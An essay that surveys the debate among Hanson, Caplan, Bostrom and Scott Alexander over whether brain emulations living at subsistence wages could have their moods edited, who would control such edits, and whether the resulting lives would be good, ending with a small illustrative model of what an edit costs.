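# Editing the moods of emulated minds living at subsistence

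## The proposal and the world it is meant for

A brain emulation, or em, is a working software copy of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then run a computer model of the whole brain that responded to sights, sounds and questions much as the original person would. Nobody can do this yet. Economists are interested in the idea because software is easy to copy, and employers who could copy a skilled worker would probably pay that worker very little. Some writers answer that low pay need not mean a bad life, because an em's moods would be part of the software and someone could adjust them directly and cheaply. Their critics doubt that anyone in charge would use such control to make workers happy, or think that contentment produced by editing falls short of a good life.

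Most of the detailed thinking about that world comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He explained emulation to the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, by comparison with an old program that its owner wants on a new computer. The owner can study the program, guess how it works and write a fresh one. Or she can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and the old program then runs as it always did. The second way requires no understanding of the program. For brains it requires cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. Nobody has to know how all those cells add up to a memory or a bad mood. (David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, also describes a slower route, in which people replace parts of their brains bit by bit.)

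Whether an em would feel anything is a separate dispute. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, granted that some people would doubt that ems feel, but pointed out that an em must at least act as if it does, because it acts like the original brain. The argument over mood assumes that ems do feel, since otherwise they would have no moods to edit.

### Why copying would push wages down

Hanson considers an emulated contract lawyer who is indifferent to whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have her skills but none of her possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which for her means that its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and pay off the loan. So she keeps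 making copies until contract lawyers' wages fall to about the lowest that any of them will accept. Even if most emulated lawyers refuse to be copied, a few willing ones are enough to push wages down this far, provided they cannot collude to keep wages up.

Let h be the cost of running one em for a year, and m the least income above h that would make a copy's life worth having in the original's eyes. The original is willing to make copies as long as the yearly wage w exceeds h + m. Each round of copying lowers w, until it settles near h + m for the capable ems with the lowest m. These ems also make the most copies, so before long most of the population values life on very little above h. They earn a subsistence wage, meaning pay that just covers the cost of running them, which is mainly hardware and energy.

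Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can outgrow output. Wages in rich countries have not collapsed this way. For a few centuries total wealth has grown faster than the population, partly because a child takes two decades to raise and train. A copied em can start work at once, so the em population could grow as fast as factories make hardware. Bryan Caplan, an economist and a friend of Hanson's, wrote at Econlib that Malthus's model has failed for biological humans for centuries but finally applies once people can copy minds like software.

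The subsistence level is a little higher than the minimum an em needs to survive. Below a certain standard of living, a further cut would lower an em's output so much that it could not afford even the reduced standard. Hanson therefore expects competition to remove only "frills", meaning consumption that does not raise long-run productivity enough to cover its cost.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) roughly estimates that once firms have scanned 1,000 people whose ems compete for jobs, and have 1,000 useful "mind tweaks" to apply to them, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities. Slack, the share of an em's output left after running costs, would then range from zero to about three quarters, the latter for an em paid four times what it costs to run. The estimate already counts mind tweaks among the things that help lower wages.

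All this is conditional. Hanson mostly assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He accepts that strong global coordination could limit copying, but thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a forum post in reply to him, opens with six ways humanity might avoid living near subsistence and a warning against confidence about the far future. Productivity might also grow fast enough to keep wages above subsistence for a while. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a related argument about human workers who compete with artificial general intelligence, and allows that technical progress might hold wages steady or raise them until land and energy become the scarce inputs. Near-subsistence wages are still a serious possibility, which is enough to make the question of mood worth considering.

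### Life at subsistence

Ems in Hanson's scenario work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. Short-lived copies called spurs do most of the work. A spur starts at the beginning of a workday and, by the end of that day, either ends or retires to a much slower and cheaper speed. Yet ems need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or grime, and they spend what leisure they have in very comfortable and beautiful virtual places.

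The combination is possible because an em's main expense is running its mind. An em doesn't eat or catch diseases, and a virtual penthouse is only a simulated room. Hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to the speed at which an em runs, so an hour of leisure at working speed costs as much as an hour of work and earns nothing. An em at subsistence is therefore short of time, but of few other things that money buys. Company is also expensive because it requires running other minds, and Hanson expects intelligent artificial characters to be too costly for most virtual worlds.

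The blogger Scott Alexander, in his review of the book at Slate Star Codex, describes a way round even that. One em spends every day on holiday. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every worker remembers a life of constant holidays, and about 99.9% of the ems are at work at any given moment.

Caplan does not believe the pleasant part of Hanson's forecast. In a second post, at Econlib (2016), he asks why the makers of ems wouldn't threaten them with hunger, pain and exhaustion, and sometimes carry out the threats to keep them credible. Hanson's answer in the book is that employers hardly ever use pain on skilled workers today, which suggests that it motivates them badly. Caplan replies that today's workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not, worked hard in fear of execution. He has a point,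 in that emulation does not itself rule out hunger. A computer can simulate hunger as easily as a feast, so the forecast that ems won't go hungry depends on what the people in control would want.

Hanson thinks these lives would be good even without mood editing. In Overcoming Bias' *Lift Up Your Eyes*, he says that most lives in poor societies hold plenty of joy and are well worth living, and he cites a ranking of the world's happiest nations headed by Nigeria, Mexico, Venezuela, El Salvador and Puerto Rico. The ranking is weak evidence about people at the edge of subsistence, because it uses national averages of self-reported happiness and includes places well above subsistence, such as Mexico and Puerto Rico. Selection is a better argument. Hanson expects the few people who are copied heavily to be unusually productive, fond of work and low in neuroticism, and he says that productive people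 are happier. Caplan, at Econlib, takes selection further and expects humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If either is right, many ems would be fairly content before anyone edited their moods.

### What an edit could change

The proposal is to leave an em's income at the level competition sets and change how its life feels. Alexander writes at Slate Star Codex that if ems are given the switches to their own reward centres, questions about leisure time "become irrelevant". He then worries that bosses might hold the switches instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has similarly claimed that an em's owner would choose its mood. Related work outside the em debate includes the philosopher David Pearce's programme to end suffering by redesigning the biology of feeling, and experiments in which researchers stimulated the reward systems of living brains.

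A mood edit is a direct change to the software behind an em's feelings. It could have any of three targets, and different arguments apply to each.

- **Hedonic tone** is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels at a given moment. An em checks the ninetieth contract of the day; before the edit the hour is tedious, and after it the hour is mildly pleasant.
- **The set point** is the level of mood to which a person tends to return after good or bad events. An em loses a close colleague and grieves. A month later it is back to its usual mood, and the edit has made that usual mood cheerful where it used to be flat.
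- **Motivation** is what pulls an em towards one activity over another. After one edit the em looks forward to the contracts and enjoys them. After a different one it cannot leave them alone and enjoys nothing about them.

The two cases under motivation show the difference between liking a thing and merely wanting it. In a passage Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson notes that ordinary people expect to choose money over sleep or a shorter commute even though they expect the choice to make them less happy. The gap between wanting and liking could be much wider for an em. Alexander imagines employers who run a simulated stimulant in every worker so that their minds never drift from the task. Such an edit acts on attention and wanting, and nobody could tell from the amount of work done whether it also added any pleasure.

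An edit to tone that makes subsistence bearable could also help bring wages down to that level. An em who feels fine on bare hardware has a low m, and will agree to be copied at wages that a gloomier em would refuse.

### Why edits would be cheap, and how far they could go

Suppose a technician wants to know whether a small change in one brain region makes dull work more pleasant. She saves an em's state, starts a batch of copies from it, applies the change to half of them and gives them all the same day's work. Because the copies begin identical, she avoids the main problem of a drug trial, the differences between patients. Hanson noted in 1994 that rerunning experiments from identical starting points would make even crude techniques powerful. Alexander adds, at Slate Star Codex, that an em has no body to suffer side effects, that an edit could act on one small region while a drug reaches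 the whole brain, and that the technician could restore any damaged subject from a saved copy.

Reversal is nearly as easy. Hanson thinks ems could afford to archive a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so an em that undid a bad edit at once would lose only a few minutes of memory. An em that waited a month would lose that month's memories, unless the edit had an off switch, which Hanson suggests for edits that suppress sexual desire. A successful edit would also spread at almost no cost. Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand clans, each made up of all the copies of one original person, and an edit that suits one member of a clan would probably suit the rest.

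This accounting leaves out the test subjects. If ems are conscious, a failed edit makes one of them miserable, even if the technician then deletes that copy. Hanson mentions the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, as ways of changing ems' values. He does not advocate them, and he suspects that ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary, but he thinks someone would use them if they worked.

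The main restriction on the proposal is Hanson's own assumption that brains will remain poorly understood, since emulation needs good models of cells but very little knowledge of how the cells are organised. In his scenario, nobody can usefully redesign an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. He expects changes such as a weaker inclination towards art, sex or parenting, or a larger or smaller brain region, and thinks ems are unlikely to lose any big human capacity completely. Tom West, a commenter at Econlib, doubted that brains would remain so poorly understood. He first suggested that people who could emulate a brain would also know enough to suppress its self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part one could cut out while the rest still works. West agreed that this is true today, but he could not imagine anyone achieving emulation without a vastly better understanding of every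 component of the brain, especially with unlimited subjects to experiment on.

West's worry has some merit, because people would also learn how brains work from the experiments that make mood edits cheap. Hanson partly concedes this in 1994, when he says that the era of uploads (his word for ems then) ends once people can modify minds substantially. Still, a crude mood edit seems possible with only a limited tweak, since psychiatric drugs already shift mood in brains that nobody fully understands. Raising hedonic tone without changing judgement, memory or attachment may require much more knowledge.

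### What would make such a life good

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it, and how good the proposal looks depends heavily on the answer. Hedonists hold that only the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience counts. On this view, poverty and twelve-hour days are bad only if they feel bad or lead to something that does, and an edit that lastingly makes an em's experience more pleasant improves its life by the same amount.

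Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. An em who wants to feel better gains from an edit to tone. Edits to motivation are more troublesome, because an em whose only remaining wish is to draft contracts gets everything it wants. Some desire theorists count only the wishes a person would keep after reflecting with full information, and they have to decide whether a wish that an employer installed can meet that test.

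Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These usually include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and most lists also include pleasure. A mood edit could then increase an emulated mind's pleasure while leaving the other goods unchanged.

The case for mood editing therefore depends on three questions. Can anyone raise an em's mood without harming its ability to work, judge and get on with others? Would the people who control the software choose to raise it? And would the resulting life be good for the em? If the first two answers were yes and the gain in feeling was large enough, a hedonist would need little further argument on the third question, but everyone else would still need to be persuaded that the life was good.

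## What competing employers would choose

In Hanson's scenario, firms compete hard enough to push wages close to the cost of hardware. If engineers could edit an em's mood cheaply and without damaging it, firms under that much pressure would presumably choose whatever mood gets the most work out of each machine. Economists and philosophers disagree about which mood that is, and about whether a cheerful em with nothing in its life but work would be a good outcome.

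### A world with no use for play

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes a scenario called All-Work-And-No-Fun, in which uploaded minds stay conscious but give up nearly everything people do for its own sake, such as joking, dancing, falling in love and raising children. People enjoy these things because the taste for them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but that taste need not help a copied mind pay for its hardware. Unbroken, repetitive work on "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure" might pay best. Bostrom uses the scenario to cast doubt on the assumption that evolution will go on producing things worth having, and does not predict that it will happen.

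A small minority could bring about this scenario. If most uploads keep their hobbies while a few work every spare hour and spend their earnings on more copies, those few become a growing share of the population. Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would make that choice if they could upload. The hobbyists might survive if the law protected what they already owned, but their share of the population and its wealth would keep shrinking. He counts that as a disaster too, because the workers would use up resources that could have supported better lives. He thinks only worldwide coordination could prevent it.

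Play may be useful as a signal. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a display that a weak bird could not fake, and a person who tells good jokes or throws lavish parties also shows wit, health or money. Ems might keep their parties for the same reason. Bostrom doubts this, because much display in nature serves to attract mates, and copied minds need no mates to reproduce. Lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches as evidence of wealth, and an auditor who could inspect an em directly would have little need to judge it by its jokes. Besides, many hard-to-fake displays have no value in themselves. His examples are fashion, gang violence and the potlatches at which rival Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed their wealth in public.

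The auditor seems the most serious threat to play, because an employer can run a test copy of an em for a day and learn more about it than from any interview or party. The point about mates is weaker, since people joke with plenty of colleagues they don't want as mates.

How the work would feel is still unclear. The edit that removed an em's interest in dancing could also make it take great pleasure in improving the eighth decimal of some measure of output. Bostrom says that a world of such workers would be radically impoverished even if they were conscious, but a hedonist's judgment would depend on whether they enjoyed their lives.

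### Which mood pays best

Ten years later, Bostrom took up that question in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He warns that readers' horror at the thought of working forever without seeing their families is little evidence of how an em would feel. How people feel at work today is slightly better evidence. He cites worldwide surveys in which most people call themselves "quite happy" or "very happy", with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Studies of how often people have recently had good and bad feelings give a net score of about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. People in richer countries report modestly higher well-being. All these figures cover people's lives in general, so they are indirect evidence even of how people feel at work.

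Bostrom thinks that weighing up an em's living conditions mostly misses the point. An em might work much harder than people do now, and it might also be free of hunger, aches and disease. Conditions like these tell us something about a human's mood because nobody can adjust a human brain very much, but someone can adjust an em's. If we learn that an em works sixteen hours a day in a bare virtual room, we know very little about how it feels until we know how someone has set its mood.

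In the economy Bostrom is considering, the owners of capital choose the moods that get them the best return on their ems. So how happy ems would be depends on which moods are most productive in the jobs ems do.

An owner who cares only about returns picks the mood setting at which the value of an em's work in a year most exceeds the cost of running it. The em's feelings matter to this choice only through their effect on output and cost. If a wretched em produces one per cent more than a cheerful one and costs the same to run, the owner picks the wretched one. If their output and costs are the same, the owner has no financial reason to prefer either, and a little kindness or a small fine would be enough to settle the choice.

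This assumes that the owner does not need the em's agreement. An employer who does need it has to pay m, the least extra income the em will accept, on top of h. Contented ems accept less, so the right to refuse gives good moods some market value even when they add nothing to output. That value may be small, because competition has already selected ems with a low m, and because an edit that made ems eager to be copied without making them happier would save the employer just as much.

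Bostrom thinks the happiness of people in the past is weak evidence of which mood an owner would pick. The argument is that if most people in most times and occupations have been at least moderately happy, then moderate happiness was probably adaptive for human minds, and it might be adaptive for minds descended from them. But a disposition that served hunter-gatherers on the savannah may not serve modified ems in virtual offices.

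Bostrom also suggests why our ancestors may have been happier than their work required. A cheerful person looks healthy, well liked and confident of the future, which may have made cheerful people popular. If so, natural selection set human mood higher than productivity required. An employer who doesn't care whether an em is popular would lower its mood again, and cheerfulness would last only as long as ems still had to impress one another. Bostrom offers this as a hypothesis and gives no evidence for it. It is an uncomfortable one for ems, because a manager who can read an em's state from the software learns nothing more from its smile. Ems who deal with customers would perhaps stay cheerful.

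In his pessimistic case, joyful minds might also use more energy than glum ones and be prone to creative leaps that employers dislike in most of their workers. A sullen or anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes could be the most productive attitude in most jobs. He asks the reader to imagine running on a steep treadmill with no break until death, more than 49 years away. He says only that we cannot rule out an em economy like this.

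The optimistic case is equally conjectural. Like Hanson, Bostrom mentions freedom from illness and pleasant virtual surroundings, such as a terrace in a spring forest. More importantly, the best state for most jobs might be "joyful eagerness", in which case the em economy could be close to paradise. The terrace is a slightly odd example, since Bostrom has just argued that surroundings hardly matter once someone can set the mood directly. Readers debated the same point in *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on *Superintelligence*. One commenter held that ems who cared about luxurious surroundings would lose out to ems who were indifferent to them and gave their whole minds to the job. Another answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being very distracting.

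The best mood probably also varies with the job. An anxious em might make a good proofreader but a terrible salesman. Bostrom allows for this when he mentions the various jobs ems would do, so neither of his cases has to hold for the whole economy.

### Hunger and frustration where they are useful

Hanson often stresses how comfortable ems could be, but in a blog post, "True Em Grit", he wrote that they should feel hunger, pain, desire and deep frustration because such feelings are useful. Readers quoted and debated the line in the comments at Overcoming Bias.

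This need not contradict Hanson's book, where he says that ems need not suffer hunger or pain. Hunger makes a body look for food, which an em working at a desk does not need to do. Frustration is harder to dismiss as unnecessary, because a programmer who is not bothered by a bug may not fix it. Hanson seems to think that ems would have whatever feelings are profitable, so his optimism depends on a guess about which feelings those are.

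One commenter argued for a bleaker conclusion, that most ems must be frustrated whatever they want. In this argument, selection shapes ems' desires until they want whatever leads to more copies of themselves. The population grows until the available hardware and energy can support no more ems. After that, most attempts to get more hardware or energy fail, so ems mostly fail to get what they want.

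Another commenter replied with pigs. Farmers raise pigs until one more pig costs as much as it is worth, and yet nothing about that limit stops every pig from being happy. If someone engineered a happier pig, farmers could replace all the others with it. The first commenter did not accept the comparison. Farmers decide which pigs breed, and they care about meat, so a pig's desires make no difference to how many descendants it has. Ems in Hanson's scenario decide for themselves whether to make copies, and those with the right desires make more. (The commenter allowed that the argument assumes selection among individual ems, and that it might fail if selection worked on larger groups of copies.)

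The distinction between ems and pigs seems right, but the conclusion is too strong. Selection favours ems who behave in ways that get them copied, and many different desires could produce that behaviour. An em who wants only to finish today's contract, and who agrees to copying whenever a client pays for it, could spread as fast as one who longs for copies but rarely gets any. Humans are already a bit like this because, as another comment in the thread points out, people who use contraception still feel lust and can satisfy it without having children. The argument also fails wherever an owner decides which ems to copy, because those ems are in the same position as the pigs. They might escape the frustration that selection would otherwise produce, but only if their owners have a reason to spare them.

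Some readers at Overcoming Bias were more hopeful. One wanted specially designed rewards to replace most punishments. Another expected "software Prozac", edits precise enough to make an em suddenly find great joy in designing weapons or whatever else its job was. This commenter would happily use it after uploading, both to enjoy unheard-of recreational drugs in free time and to love the toil during working hours, and saw no reason to make a toiling em that doesn't love its work. An owner would have no reason to withhold that love if it added no expense and didn't interfere with the work, but would also have no reason to provide it if it didn't improve the work.

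### Who holds the switch

The commenter who wants software Prozac would be taking it by choice. Scott Alexander, in his 2016 review at Slate Star Codex, worries more about edits that an employer makes. His first example is a simulated stimulant, which employers would have no obvious reason to withhold once its side effects hardly mattered. He also mentions a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts and starts to wonder about philosophy. In Alexander's version, the employer would raise the em's dose instead of terminating it.

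The next step is wireheading, which means stimulating a mind's reward system directly, so that reward no longer depends on what the mind does or what happens to it. Alexander notes that Hanson's book about emulated minds never uses the word. Wireheading a living person takes expensive brain surgery, but in an em it would take only a line of code, and Alexander expects it to become nearly universal.

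The outcome depends on who controls the switch. A worker who controls it can feel good at any time, so Alexander thinks its lack of leisure would stop mattering. He does not address the possibility that a worker who can have unlimited pleasure without earning it may stop working, and an em that stops working cannot pay for its hardware. Competition would then leave mostly ems who use the switch sparingly, whose drive to work does not depend on reward, or who use the switch to enjoy the job, as the software Prozac enthusiast proposed.

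A boss with the switch can make an em feel pleasure when it pleases the boss, and the em might get none from friendship, music or a day off. Alexander says that slavery "isn't nearly as abject" as this. A slave can obey while hating the work and hoping to escape, but an em whose boss controls its rewards could lose the wish to escape along with everything else it used to want. If the boss adds the stimulants, the em never thinks about anything except its task.

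According to Alexander, Hanson has three reasons to expect little slavery among ems: the rule of law would be strong, slaves are less productive than free workers, and employers gain little by enslaving someone they could pay a subsistence wage. The third reason does not apply to the reward switch. A boss who controls a worker's rewards can influence how hard it works and what it cares about, which would be useful even if wages could go no lower.

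An em worker could also be free in some respects and not in others. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control of one's pain, actions and income as distinct property rights, and calls people slaves when someone else owns all of them. An em could therefore keep its wages and its right to resign while an employer controlled what it felt, though that right would mean little if the employer could also edit the em's wish to resign. An em could also control its own moods and still be very poor, and the case for mood editing depends on this arrangement.

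Most people would presumably refuse to give an employer control of their moods, but Alexander points out that an em economy could ignore the 99% who are horrified and copy the 1% who don't mind. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* thought that some people facing starvation would agree to extensive changes to their minds in return for little more than a promise not to leave them in abject pain. Another commenter objected that evolved brains strongly resist giving away their labour for nothing. The reply was that the employer might be the em's own clan, so working for it would be much like helping close relatives.

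A clan is partly worker and partly boss. The copies who run it have much the same temperament as the copies they edit, and could try an edit on themselves first, which might make them more careful. But they would still be competing with other clans, and a clan that refused a profitable but unpleasant edit would give up the profit.

Employers might also want to edit ems' moods for reasons other than output. One reader at Overcoming Bias asked what would stop a revolution, since the first ems would need leisure and spend some of it thinking about how unfairly the rich treated them. Someone who controlled their moods could make sure they didn't mind this treatment.

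### Whether focus makes good workers

Hanson answered Alexander in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. He accepts that competition would change minds somewhat, but thinks Alexander has "too little respect" for what the existing parts of a human mind do. Those parts exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so an employer would do better to repair and repurpose them than to throw most of them out.

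Hanson gives some examples. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain does not seem to depend much on how motivated they are, so a drug that increased motivation would not replace the breaks. People whose minds wander neglect the immediate task but may notice a hidden problem or an opportunity. People who do only their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who look after their relationships and attend to office politics. Love and sex can help form and maintain relationships. The last example is Alexander, who was then a full-time psychiatrist and still wrote long, careful essays. Hanson doubts that Alexander would get much more done on drugs that made him forget sex and concentrate harder.

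The argument about breaks is weaker for ems than for people. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander quotes figures from Hanson's book: mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute of work, and rest restores it at about 1% per minute, so a worker needs about one minute of rest for every ten minutes of work. An em's employer can avoid this rest by using saved copies. In Alexander's example, the employer saves a copy of an emulated surgeon after one good night's sleep. The surgeon operates until it gets tired, and the employer then deletes it and starts the rested copy on the next patient. The employer can repeat this forever.

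Such restarts suit only jobs in which today's work does not depend on remembering yesterday's. Hanson told a commenter at Econlib that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers. An employer who kept restarting a worker from the same morning would lose that knowledge. So breaks might survive in long careers and disappear from short, self-contained tasks. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work.

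His points about wandering attention and friendship seem stronger, at least for jobs that require judgement. But they are claims about averages, and an employer does not need an edit that improves every worker. A commenter on Overcoming Bias imagines researchers finding a change that lets an em do the same work with 10% less processing power. Copies of that em could take over a whole industry and pay the researchers 5% of their wages as a licence fee. Fees that large would lead many people to look for any job in which a wandering mind was a waste.

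If Hanson is nonetheless right that the most productive ems would keep most of their human nature, that would count against Alexander's forecast of workers who think only about their work. It would do much less to answer Bostrom, because boredom, envy and worry also helped our ancestors compete. An employer who kept human traits because they were useful might keep worry as well as friendship. Hanson claims only that workers who think solely about work would not be the most productive in the early em era his book describes, and he offers no assurance about the long term.

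### Choosing docile people to copy

Bryan Caplan doubts that employers would need to edit anybody. Writing at Econlib, he expects firms to pick the most "robot-like" humans, who are humble, uncomplaining workaholics. If they do, Hanson cannot use ordinary workers as a guide to ems, because firms will have passed over ordinary workers.

Caplan expects these ems to be slaves. In a later post at Econlib (2016), he reasons that biological humans would at first control which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they would make both choices out of self-interest. He thinks employers' only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that they don't know how much each worker could produce, and copying would let them find out. An employer could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve and then hold every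 other copy to the same standard.

He explains in a reply to Hanson, also at Econlib, that harsh quotas are wasteful when people differ and a slave-owner can't tell what each is capable of. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of his slaves. Copies of one person differ very little, so the owner can set a quota that nearly all of them will meet if they are frightened enough.

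But Caplan also argues, in another Econlib post (2016), that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners need not spend resources on torturing and scaring them. An owner who relied on terror would have frightened ems, while one who picked docile people could leave them alone, and they might be reasonably content. The second case seems more likely on Caplan's own assumptions, since he thinks employers can choose whom to copy. Still, docile people are not always happy. Some obey because they enjoy being useful and others because they expect nothing better, and an employer who looked only at output might not notice which kind he had copied.

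Hanson grants part of this. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* cites average work weeks of 68 to 75 hours for men in the United States, France and Germany between about 1820 and 1850, and adds that workers in rich countries now accept more open ranking and command than most foragers or farmers would have. Ems could go somewhat further in this direction and still be recognisably human. Hanson rejects the extreme version, saying that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical labour, and that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates that way.

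*Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post by Hanson on Overcoming Bias, reports that he and Caplan both expect competition to find the most productive combination of people to scan, mental tweaks and working habits. Hanson says that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asks Caplan to name any who are. He had challenged Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*. Caplan judged the claims there 80% wrong, while Hanson, going by Caplan's verdicts, counted 12 wrong out of 19. Half of those 12 came from Caplan's assumption that ems would be robot-like, so a good deal of Hanson's forecast depends on their temperament.

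Neither Caplan's nor Hanson's evidence fits the case very well. Caplan's main example, Stalin's nuclear scientists, is one group working on one project. Hanson's few hundred star performers mostly had to set their own goals and compete for their positions, which an em who processes insurance claims doesn't have to do. Docile people could be better at processing claims but worse at running the company.

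Hanson also raises an objection in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that does not depend on productivity. The first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must expect decent treatment afterwards, unless someone kills them against their will. This gives the first volunteers some bargaining power, but their copies have much less, because whoever holds a scan can run it again without asking anyone, unless the law forbids it.

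If Caplan is right about selection, employers would have less reason to edit moods than either Alexander or Bostrom supposes. Editing would do little to improve an em who already loves long hours and never complains. Ems' moods would then stay near those of their originals, so the happiness of billions of ems would depend heavily on the temperaments of the few people firms chose to scan.

### Disagreements of fact and of value

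Hanson and Caplan disagree mostly about whether docile people do complex work as well as independent ones, and whether fear makes people productive when they cannot leave. These are factual questions, as are Bostrom's question about the most productive mood and the dispute over whether daydreaming improves work enough to justify the time it takes. If ems existed, a firm could settle much of this in a week by giving copies of one worker the same tasks in a hundred different moods. Until then, the evidence has to come from people and animals, whose moods nobody can set so exactly. Who would control ems' moods is also a factual question, but it depends on law and politics as much as on productivity, and no experiment on a single worker would answer it.

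Experiments would not settle Alexander's disagreement with Hanson. On Slate Star Codex, he grants that an em era in which everyone is really happy working eighteen hours a day is hard to argue against on utilitarian grounds. He dislikes it anyway, as many readers dislike *Brave New World*, and would defend his values even if they are provincial and arbitrary. He is not sure what it would mean for fully drugged ems to be conscious, since they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness. The best he can say for liberal wireheading is that it resembles a weak version of a world converted into "hedonium", matter arranged purely to produce pleasure, though a hedonist would count that resemblance in its favor.

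Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Alexander values only leisure and can see nothing worthwhile in people absorbed by their work, even though, Hanson says, most of the people we admire are workaholics. This is a little unfair, because Alexander objects to workers who cannot think about anything else, and the workaholics we admire usually can. Bostrom's view is somewhere between theirs. He thinks any plausible assessment must count how ems feel, but that a world of constantly pleased workers might still be deeply objectionable on other grounds.

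Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he can predict their universal slavery without worrying that they would suffer. He writes at Econlib that he hopes the age of em arrives, because docile ems would be no threat to humanity.

Hanson advises people who dislike the em world to consider it from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reprints, he compares these critics to parents who want to disown their children and should study the children's lives first. The advice is good when employers have selected ems but not edited them, because the ems' enjoyment at least comes from a real person's character. It is much less helpful once employers can set moods, since they might have edited an em to praise its own life.

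## A worked example of what a mood edit costs and is worth

If a good mood makes an em slower or more expensive to run, the obvious way to pay for it is out of slack. A small model gives an idea of what slack could cover. Suppose a worker produces 1.00 in each round of work and costs 0.90 to run, which leaves slack of 0.10, or 10% of output. The worker's welfare is 1, on a scale where 0 is a life no better or worse for the worker than no life at all. A mood edit would raise its welfare to 6. All these numbers are illustrative. The welfare figures are invented, but a few people have tried to estimate the slack.

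### How much slack there might be

Peter McCluskey, a private investor who reviewed *The Age of Em* in *Book review*, wanted to know whether Hanson expected wages 1% above subsistence or 50%. A comment under the review guesses that 10% is typical, with some variation between individuals. Hanson probably wrote it, since the commenter admits that he should have been clearer on the point. (Wages 10% above running costs leave slack of about 9%, because slack is a share of output. The model rounds this up.)

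Hanson gave a slightly different answer under his own name in *4 Age of Em Web Reviews*. In the United States, a worker at the 90th percentile of productivity produces about twice as much as one at the 10th, and in developing countries about five times as much. He guesses that this ratio would fall to 1.1 or 1.2 among ems, which might leave a typical em about two free hours a day. He expects ems to spend most of that time competing for status.

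A more explicit calculation gives a smaller figure. In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the paperback of his book, Hanson considers two clans competing for the same job. The more productive clan can charge more than its rival, in proportion to its extra productivity, and keep the difference. If firms pick the best of ten billion people, and productivity is distributed like today's wages, the best person at a task is four or five times as productive as the median person but only a little over 3% more productive than the runner-up. That 3% would buy about 20 minutes of extra leisure in a ten-hour day. Hanson thinks 20 minutes is too low, partly because real talent has more extreme values than his formula allows and partly because the top clans might collude a little. If ems' incomes were spaced like the fortunes of the five richest people on Earth, each about 10% richer than the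 next, the best em could afford an hour.

Two reviewers expected much more slack than this. The economist Peter St Onge thought ems would cost so little to run that wages would be billions of times above subsistence. Hanson replied that St Onge could not imagine how little an extra worker might be worth. Neerav Kingsland, who works on education reform, suggested that copying oneself might become taboo, as teenage pregnancy is. Hanson thinks wages would still fall if ems who copied freely were only as common as teenage parents. He adds in *Age of Em Criticism* that an extra worker was worth very little in most pre-industrial societies, despite taboos against having children.

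Who spends the slack also matters. A reader of *Boost For Being Best* objected that a clan might not use its surplus for workers' leisure or share it among them, and Hanson agreed that it isn't obvious what clans would do. A clan's managers could put the whole 10% into training and new copies, leaving the workers no budget for happiness.

### Four possible edits

An edit that raises welfare from 1 to 6 might also change how much the worker produces. The table covers four possibilities. Its last column assumes that workers spend everything they produce on running workers in the next round, and that copying is free. An unedited worker's output of 1.00 then pays for 1.00/0.90 ≈ 1.11 workers.

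| Worker | Output | Left after running costs | Workers it can run next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| Edit raises output by 5% | 1.05 | 0.15 | 1.17 |
| Edit leaves output unchanged | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| Edit lowers output by 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.06 |
| Edit lowers output by 15% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.94 |

An edit that raises output by 5% pays for itself, so even an employer who doesn't care about anyone's happiness would install it. If edited and unedited workers start in equal numbers, the edited ones outnumber the unedited ones 100 to 1 after about 95 rounds.

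If the edit doesn't change an em's output, it costs nothing, and competition neither spreads nor removes it. Its use then depends on somebody wanting it. An employer who needs the em's consent to copying might, since contented ems accept lower wages.

An edit that lowers output by 15% leaves the worker 0.05 short of its running costs each round, and someone else has to cover the shortfall to keep it running. One unedited worker's slack of 0.10 would support two such workers, but the unedited worker would have to agree to pay, or the law would have to require it to.

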